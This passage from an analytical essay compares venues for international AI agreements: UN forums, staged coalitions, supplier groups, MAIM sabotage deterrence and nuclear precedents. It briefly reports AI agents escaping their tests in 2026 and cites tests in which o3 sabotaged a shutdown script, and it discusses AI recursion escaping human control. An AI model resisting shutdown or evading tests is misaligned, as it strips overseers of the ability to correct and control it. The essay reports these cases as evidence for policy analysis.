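The same effort by two developers removes about a sixth of the danger in the first case and about four-fifths in the second. Someone who thinks the world resembles the second case has good reason to begin with the United States and China.

But the second case may not last. Suppose the two leaders keep their promise, but the other eight gain more capable systems and the risk from each rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The total climbs back to about 8.5 per cent, which wipes out nearly all the benefit of the agreement. Judging by the delays that Epoch AI and AISI measured, this could happen well before a treaty could bring in new members.

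The sums treat each developer's risk as independent, but many smaller developers build on models that the leaders publish. A safeguard that survived copying would lower the risk from all these developers at once, and a hidden flaw would raise it. The leaders would therefore matter more than their own share of the risk suggests.

The coverage argument is much stronger for the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen than for the risk of losing control of the newest and most expensive systems. Few companies can afford to build those systems, so the risk of losing control probably stays concentrated. The pathogen risk begins once models reach a certain level of skill, and the number of people with access keeps growing after that.

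### Vetoes, delay and weak agreements

Critics of open forums say that a text acceptable to every government will require very little of any of them. The advisory body's own recommendations partly support this view. It proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, help for poorer countries and a small office in the UN Secretariat. It also considered an international agency with powers to verify and enforce, but found that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

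The experts left room to change course, suggesting that governments might need such an agency if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could contain, or if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner. They also warned that if governments waited for a threat to appear, it could be too late to respond. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 are closer to systems that nobody could contain than anything the experts could consider in 2024.

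Supporters of open forums reply that states don't have to negotiate by consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, the treaty's supporters put the same text to a vote in the UN General Assembly, where 154 states voted for it and only those three voted against.

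A majority vote can adopt a treaty, but it does not bind the outvoted states. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. A majority can therefore bypass an obstructive state whose participation is not essential. With AI, the most likely objectors include the two governments whose developers most need restraining. Both also have vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block UN sanctions against itself for breaking the rules.

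States can develop common standards without a treaty. The advisory body points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's laws, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. Civil aviation has a stronger penalty, since states can refuse market access to airlines that do not meet international safety standards. Either method could discourage states from staying outside an AI agreement. But the legitimacy argument applies directly to the task force, because it began as a small club writing rules that others came under pressure to follow.

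The more serious complaint is that these forums are slow. The General Assembly began work on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2006, and the treaty entered into force in 2014. Even a fraction of that time would cover several generations of AI models. Supporters answer that a treaty can take effect without every state if it sets a sensible condition for entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set too strict a condition. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and three decades after its adoption several of them, including the United States and China, still have not.

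The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a better rule for entry into force. It needed only eleven ratifications, provided that the ratifying states accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, sixteen months after it opened for signature. It also has a voting rule that would be very useful for AI. A qualified majority of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

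An AI treaty could copy this by counting compute instead of chemicals. If American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, as estimated, a two-thirds threshold could not be reached without the United States, but the treaty could start without China. To require both countries, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 90 per cent, which would give a veto to any other group of states with a tenth of the total. They could instead name the two countries in the text, but the treaty could then stall as the test ban did.

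## The case for small groups and agreements made in stages

The Montreal Protocol started small and stayed open to new members. Supporters of staged agreements want to do the same deliberately for AI. They see the choice between bilateral and multilateral venues largely as a question of which governments should move first and which separate bargains should then bring in the rest.

The nuclear regime already mixes venues in this way. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier describes the spread of nuclear weapons as many Prisoner's Dilemmas between local rivals. He argues that the superpowers could combine threats and bribes to hold these rivals back, and that such bilateral diplomacy is an efficient part of a multilateral regime. American security guarantees are one such bribe, since a protected ally has less need of its own bomb.

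### Beginning with the most willing

Many international organisations began with far fewer members than their designers hoped they would eventually have. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) examines what standard candidates should meet, and in what order and how fast they should be admitted. It argues that starting with the states most committed to cooperation and admitting others later can produce a deeper agreement than including everybody from the start. A deep agreement is one that makes states do much more than they would have done anyway.

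Suppose five states want AI rules with strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. If all five write the rule by majority vote, they will probably settle on 6, because three would vote against anything stricter and three against anything looser. If the three strictest states write the rule first, they settle on 8. They then admit the other two under a charter that requires four votes out of five to change the rule. Only three members would like to relax it, so it stays at 8.

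The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If a simple majority could change the terms, the two newcomers would join the most lenient founder to lower them to 6, and the gain from starting small would be lost. A consensus rule is often an obstacle in a large forum, but it would protect a strict agreement that a small group had already reached.

Latecomers also need a reason to accept a rule much stricter than they would have chosen. Trade agreements give them one because members can keep tariffs high against outsiders. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries and included more than three-quarters of all states by 1994 (Thompson and Verdier 2014, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*). By contrast, a country outside an AI safety agreement still benefits when members hold back. Members would therefore have to offer those who join something they could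 withhold from outsiders, such as chips or access to their markets.

The argument is also difficult to apply to AI because the most willing states may not be the ones that matter most. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with the most willing, whereas Naím's minilateral group consists of those that matter most. Canada and Spain might accept strict limits on frontier AI years before the United States or China did, but they have little frontier development to limit.

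### The cost of offering everyone the same terms

A government that wants others to accept a rule may have to compensate them. It can offer them all one deal or negotiate with each separately. A common deal has to be generous enough for the state that finds compliance most burdensome, so every other state receives more than it needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but the sponsor has to negotiate, monitor and maintain each one. These transaction costs add up quickly. If a hundred countries all negotiated in pairs, they would need 4,950 sets of talks.

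Suppose a sponsor wants ten states to accept a rule. Compliance costs two of them 10 each and the other eight 2 each. A common deal must pay all ten states 10, or 100 altogether, while separate deals pay each state only what it needs, or 36 altogether. In Thompson and Verdier's model, every deal costs the same amount, K, to negotiate. The common deal therefore costs 100 + K and the ten separate deals cost 36 + 10K, so separate deals are cheaper only when K is below about 7.1.

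The last column of the table uses a relaxed version of the model, in which negotiating with one state takes fewer resources than negotiating with ten.

| Approach | Incentives | Total if every deal costs 10 | Total if a common deal costs 10 and a separate one 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common deal | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Ten separate deals | 36 | 136 | 86 |
| A common deal plus two top-ups | 36 | 66 | 56 |

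A mixture costs the sponsor least in both columns. The sponsor offers all ten states a common deal worth 2 and adds 8 for each of the two reluctant ones, so it needs three deals instead of ten. Thompson and Verdier expect mixtures wherever transaction costs and the member surplus are both high, and they find them in trade and climate policy. Investment treaties follow a standard template, which keeps transaction costs low, so governments have signed more than 2,700 bilateral ones.

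The sponsor could also leave out the two reluctant states, which would lower the total to 26. Including them adds 40 when every deal costs 10, so it makes sense only if the sponsor values each state's membership at 20 or more.

This result is troubling for AI because limits on frontier AI would burden most countries lightly and the United States and China heavily, so the states hardest to include are also the ones an agreement most needs. Climate policy ran into the same problem. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only 38 countries took on binding emissions targets, and the two largest emitters, China and the United States, were not among them.

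It is also hard to imagine a sponsor that could afford to pay the United States or China to hold back. Thompson and Verdier assume a founder with an ample budget and members that honor the agreement after signing. Their model therefore seems a better guide to how Washington and Beijing might recruit other countries than to how they might reach a deal with each other.

Even then, the sponsor would need to know what compliance costs each state. If it doesn't, the eight states with low costs have an incentive to claim that they also need 10. Ten separate deals would then cost 200, compared with 110 for the common one. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a uniform offer is better when costs are hidden. Governments could easily exaggerate what an AI limit would cost them, because nobody knows what the projects they gave up would have been worth.

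Poorer countries may also prefer a single treaty because it lets them negotiate as a group and resist pressure that each would struggle to resist alone. If a sponsor saves money through separate deals, some of the savings may come at these countries' expense.

### Two groups of suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries began meeting in London the following year to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. One, France, had not joined the NPT, so the small group included an important supplier that the open treaty did not cover. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the members began to control dual-use goods as well. They also agreed to make major nuclear sales to states without nuclear weapons only if the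 buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The group now has 48 members.

The Australia Group coordinates export licences for goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had built up its chemical arsenal during its war with Iran partly by buying materials through ordinary trade, and in 1985 Australia brought together fifteen countries to prevent such purchases. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. If one member has refused a sale, any other member is supposed to consult it before approving the same sale, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier.

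The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group both work by consensus, and neither rests on a treaty of its own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met five years after the NPT took effect, and it tightened rules that the treaty had left loose. The Australia Group started eight years before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. A small group can therefore help prepare for an open treaty or strengthen one that already exists.

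Excluded states, notably Iran, have long complained that these groups are cartels. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the biological and chemical conventions contain similar promises about peaceful trade. Yet these groups may still restrict what a non-member can buy, even if it has renounced all these weapons.

Members reply that the same treaties forbid them to help others build the weapons, so they need some way to examine sales. Each government also issues its own licences, and the groups set no prices or sales quotas. These are good arguments for the right to refuse a dangerous sale, but they do not answer the charge of favouritism. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its full-safeguards requirement, although India had never joined the NPT and an Indian nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

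Groups of suppliers also become less effective as more countries learn to make the goods they control. In the early 2000s, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ordered parts for uranium centrifuges from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A suppliers' group for advanced chips would face the same problem if more companies learned to make them.

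### Staged designs for AI

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz covers in her review, resembles a suppliers' group for AI. Participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The promise to share partly answers the cartel complaint. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation are precedents, since both help their members with peaceful uses of the technologies they police, as Wasil and colleagues point out.

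*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled instead on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. It would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would oversee its developers, and the organisation would check whether the country met an agreed minimum standard. Governments with leading developers might accept this more readily than foreign inspections, because company secrets would be less likely to leak.

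They want experts and officials from countries with and without frontier AI to manage the negotiations, with input from all UN members. They also advise governments to consider starting parallel talks in a smaller group that could expand. This may be the only way to get an agreement soon. It could also help the wider talks, because a government that blocks them gains less if the others can go ahead without it.

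Other countries would join mainly for access to markets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. For poorer countries, the organisation could monitor companies as a service, which would make joining cheap. Trager and colleagues also suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to write the trade penalties into its own law to be certified. Violators would then be punished unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas punishment usually requires governments to act together, which they often fail to do.

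These penalties would work well against a small exporter but much less well against the United States. A coalition that refused American goods and services containing uncertified AI would have to give up much of the software its own economy runs on. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether someone had used uncertified AI to design a car part. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could move its riskiest work into a military programme. Trager and colleagues chose this scope because they expect serious risks to arise first in civilian systems and expect military arms control to take longer.

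Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, have drafted a much more demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council to run it and could later add other powerful states. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

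The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

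Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the two governments would have to use that time to recruit other countries. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, given American and Chinese influence. The two governments would also offer them security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

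Countries that refused to join would first lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements, which seems to allow the use of force. A small country could therefore face severe penalties for rejecting rules it had no part in writing.

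Scher and colleagues accept that neither founder would sign the agreement today, so they propose stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency measures. But waiting makes the final stage harder. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so after three years a training run at their upper limit could match one that needs 27 times as much computation today. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms, but those restrictions would start only once governments had agreed to them.

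Under some proposals, a coalition of middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, would start without either superpower, agree on common safety rules and pool resources for testing and computing. Smaller countries could join to get a share of those resources and more bargaining power than they have alone. Developers from countries that refused could lose access to the members' markets. If the Netherlands and South Korea took part, the coalition could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or the memory that AI chips need.

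The founders of such a coalition would probably be among the most willing states, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. But most of the world's AI compute would lie outside the agreement at first. Carrying out a threat to cut off the supply of chipmaking machines would also hurt the members, because they buy chips from the same factories. The coalition could still write a rule and try it out before the two powers were ready for one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

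## The case against relying on agreements in any venue

The proposals so far assume that rival governments could come to want restraint and would then keep their word. Some critics doubt one or both assumptions, so they think the choice of venue hardly matters.

### Rivals who cheat

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay by Dodge and Hochberg (2026). They claim that China wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They say the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not.

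They offer no direct evidence of this intention, but infer it from China's conduct under trade agreements. They compare that conduct with the Soviet Union's under nuclear treaties and Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. The German case is instructive because better inspections would not have helped the other governments, which knew about the violations but lacked the will to act.

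Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in AI, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. But this argument depends on the first claim, because a limit that both countries obeyed would preserve the American lead. That would give China a reason to refuse the limit.

Skeptics of international agreements draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that arms control fails between serious adversaries because states hostile enough to need a treaty are too hostile to agree on a useful one.

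The main reply is that Washington and Moscow signed their Cold War treaties while expecting each other to cheat. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, a protection they would not have needed if they had trusted each other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute, and in 1989, after years of denials, Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

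Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, a treaty can work despite some cheating. It fails if the violator benefits before anyone can react, or if nobody is checking for violations, as with the secret Soviet programme under the biological weapons ban.

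AI makes Nitze's standard harder to meet because a hidden AI project might produce something decisive within months, whereas a radar takes years to build. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

Arms control's overall record is also hard to interpret. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the Cold War nuclear order "remarkably successful", since few states acquired the bomb and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But that order included American security guarantees, NATO, early-warning systems and export controls as well as treaties, so its success was only partly due to the treaties.

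The claim that open societies comply while closed ones cheat is partly right. Journalists, courts or disgruntled employees could expose a secret American programme, while a Chinese one would face much less scrutiny of this kind. That is a good reason for the United States to insist on intrusive inspections, which would burden the more open country less. It is a weaker reason to avoid agreements altogether, especially since a democracy can also abandon its commitments openly, as the United States did with the Iran deal.

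Some agreements need very little trust. If China ignored a direct line for AI incidents, the United States would be roughly as well off as it was without one. Exchanges of safety technology need more trust, and this can be true even when the agreement is politically modest. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

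Dodge and Hochberg's own essay contains a reason to try modest agreements. They cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These were contrived tests of a model from 2025, but if the problem persists in stronger systems, it threatens the country that builds them as much as its rivals.

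### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A second group of critics accepts that nuclear treaties did some good but doubts that AI can have anything similar. Kissinger and Allison noted that private companies, not governments, lead AI development. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the US military now depends on civilian innovation, which it once led, and that this gives Washington a further reason not to restrain the companies. The experts who would advise on the rules may also have money at stake, which was less true of nuclear scientists on government programmes.

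The ease of copying AI also leaves less time to negotiate. McNamara, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. The difficulty of making a bomb helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons in the meantime. Hatz notes in a review that releasing a trained model has no close nuclear parallel, and that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect.

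Civilian use may be the deepest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein in one day, with no change an inspector could see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the essay containing this example.) Banning capable AI models would take useful tools away from hospitals and banks, which banning nuclear warheads did not. Governments also lack a shared understanding of the danger. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the present disagreement about AI with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima, which left nobody in doubt about what the weapon could do.

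A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, distinguishes rules on how people use AI from rules on what anyone may develop. A government can enforce rules on use at home. Rules on development face problems of verification, national self-interest and the loss of benefits from whatever is restricted. The paper does not call governance impossible, but it warns against assuming that development is as easy to regulate as use.

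These differences are a strong reason not to copy a nuclear treaty clause by clause, but a weaker reason to reject all agreements. The point about private companies is also easy to overstate. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and that the company then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. They think the order was vague and misguided, but it is still an example of a government restraining a leading developer.

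Companies can find ways around government restrictions if they have time. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American tariffs and export controls failed to pull companies out of China because most companies rerouted their business, and that AI cooperation could do better if it starts before similar habits form. For chips, those habits may already be forming. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

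The parts of the nuclear analogy that hold up are mostly ways of thinking about rivalry. Hatz finds that writers draw on nuclear history for theories of deterrence and stability, warnings about what failed, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses don't depend on AI resembling a bomb. In one of the works she reviews, Mauricio Baker goes further and argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

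McNamara would keep the idea of strategic stability, in which rivals manage their competition so that neither feels driven to a dangerous step. He would also revive Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), a Cold War scheme in which one power makes a small concession, invites the others to match it, and persists for a while even if they are slow to respond. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. But a concession from a power that is behind gives the leaders little reason to slow down, which limits the scheme's value.

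### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative to a treaty is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

The reasoning starts from the fear that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the most likely route to such dominance is a "recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and a small lead grows rapidly. A recursion could also escape human control, which would endanger everyone. Rival states therefore have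 a strong motive to disrupt the project before it finishes.

Rival governments also have the means to stop such a project, because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. Their options range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes. If every government expects its rivals to act in this way, none should think a bid for sole control is worth attempting. The threat is to stop the project before it succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards as in nuclear deterrence.

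The most detailed criticism is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to communicate the line and monitor it. Fully automated AI research meets these conditions poorly as a red line. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and once the process is complete there may be little time to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also questions whether states can reliably observe one another's progress.

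Sabotage also may not do enough damage. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

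An example with invented numbers shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter a government from racing. Suppose the government values winning at 100, would lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project, and gets 0 if it gives up. Racing is the better choice unless sabotage works more than about 91 per cent of the time. If the threatened loss rises to 100, sabotage has to work only half the time. But inflicting a loss that large means attacking much more than an AI project, which brings the two countries close to war. MIRI describes this as a shift from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which does enough harm to outweigh the gains from success.

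Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that frightened governments would attack on poor information even without a deterrence framework. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work, citing the United States, which has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They think deterrence is useful even if it only slows a rival and makes it spend money on protection.

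That last benefit could later become a problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protect their projects well enough against sabotage, the only remaining threat will be a missile strike. Yet some of the alternatives recommend such protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter hostile military AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. A country could do much of this alone. But if two governments each protect their own data centres while keeping the ability to attack the other's, each may suspect the other of preparing a bid for dominance.

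Deterrence therefore requires a lot of communication. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three people who first proposed MAIM, says the United States "must make clear" where it stands on destabilising projects by rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing dialogue about red lines and say that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need transparency to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure transparency. It would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which a treaty would probably limit too.

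The United States and China could agree on red lines bilaterally, but Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Any state able to carry out serious sabotage would therefore need to understand the rules. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war, but restraint and assurance also depend on what the other side does.

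### Staying ahead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to rely on developing AI as fast as possible and on keeping chips, manufacturing tools, software and skilled people away from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite estimates that control over these inputs will be half as effective in five to ten years, and think good enforcement could extend that to ten.

They call this a unilateral policy, but it depends on "focused pressure" on allies and on coordination among their industries. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to keep refusing sales, and someone would have to catch smugglers. In practice, this is a suppliers' group with much the same membership and compliance problems as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

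The size of the American lead is also in doubt. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, even though the United States tightened its export controls in the meantime. The gap might have narrowed faster without those controls.

A lead of a few months leaves little time for safety work. In Hatz's review, Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite very tight security. He expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, so a developer that postpones safety work until its system is nearly finished will still have rivals close behind.

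### What would prove the sceptics right

Defenders of arms control expect some cheating, so evidence that China had broken an AI agreement would not settle the argument. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if a state broke a monitored limit and gained a decisive advantage before others could respond. Governments could test whether inspectors can detect violations before any treaty exists, by hiding a large training run in a friendly country and asking inspectors to find it. If inspectors repeatedly failed, that would be serious evidence against limits on development. So would a case in which governments found a violation and chose to do nothing, as happened under the Treaty of Versailles.

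If developers could create catastrophic capabilities with small amounts of ordinary hardware, the critics of the nuclear analogy would be right about the most important point, because inspectors would have little to count no matter how many states had signed an agreement.

The strongest evidence for deterrence would be a government that stopped a dangerous project because it feared sabotage, without any negotiation. MIRI asks why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, beyond imposing export controls, if the case for deterrence is as strong as its supporters believe. Those who favour a technological lead would need to show that the lead had grown for several years under export controls, and that the leading developers had used the extra time to make their systems safer.

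The lack of a treaty is weak evidence for any of these views. The United States and China have not yet offered each other a verifiable limit on frontier AI, so neither has had the chance to accept, refuse or violate one.

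## Whether agreements between great powers bring in other states

Advocates of starting with the United States and China expect other governments to join later, while critics expect those governments to resist rules they did not write. Five weapons negotiations offer some evidence. In 1946 the United States proposed a universal plan at the United Nations before the Soviet Union had agreed to it, and the plan failed. In the other four, the great powers agreed on at least part of the text among themselves, and most countries eventually joined.

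### A universal plan that one great power refused

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that a UN commission should work on the control of atomic energy, but they did not agree on the terms of that control.

American officials then wrote the terms alone. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department prepared a report with a board of technical advisers. The financier Bernard Baruch added his own views and presented the result to the commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium and thorium. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. In his speech, Baruch (1946) also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect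 a violator.

Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would disarm before anyone had built a system of control. He wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a cable from the US embassy in Moscow (Smith, 1946).

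The United States had enough votes to pass the report of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations lists Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Britain, France, China and the Netherlands as willing to accept the report as drafted. It passed on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But according to Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council, would not accept that report or the next one. The talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

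Private talks between Washington and Moscow might not have done any better. Wu criticises American officials for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The choice of a universal forum therefore probably did not cause the failure, though it allowed the Americans to win ten votes without getting any closer to the Soviet vote they needed.

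### Three governments and a test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They disagreed mainly about underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted seven. An eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva debated the difference without resolving it.

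The three governments then dropped underground tests from the ban. Their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. They opened it to other states in August, and more than a hundred signed within months. No other government had helped to write the text, and each of the three governments could veto any amendment. When other parties called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed.

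Most states joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty because they were giving up only tests they had no plans to carry out, and they hoped for less radioactive fallout. States could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, which made signing easy for governments that did not recognise one another. East Germany signed in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington. A similar arrangement would be another way to bring Taiwan into an AI agreement.

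France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty because both were developing nuclear weapons and wanted to test them. President Kennedy had told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. States that gave up little by joining the treaty did so quickly, but it did not stop the French and Chinese tests, which were the most important ones to prevent.

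### How other states changed the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from a small country, Ireland, whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed restrictions at the UN in 1958. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany gave both Cold War alliances a reason to be interested.

The superpowers first had to agree on what nuclear arrangements they could have with their own allies. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) explains that both at first kept nuclear weapons from other countries, but this policy was weakening by about 1960. The Soviet Union had promised to help China get nuclear weapons, and the United States was considering a nuclear force shared with its NATO allies. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed such a force. The two sides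 broke the deadlock in late 1966, after American interest in the plan had faded.

The United States still kept its own nuclear weapons on allied territory. When American allies asked about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty (Alberque 2017), Washington told them that the treaty covered only what it prohibited, and that it did not prohibit these deployments. Moscow did not publicly challenge that reading. This understanding made the treaty acceptable to NATO, but other states were still objecting to the understanding at the 2026 review conference.

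On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Geneva committee. They left the article on safeguards blank because they had not agreed on it. Over the next nine months, other states obtained significant changes to the text.

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | A right to civilian nuclear energy and to exchange information | Adds equipment and materials, and a duty to help other parties |
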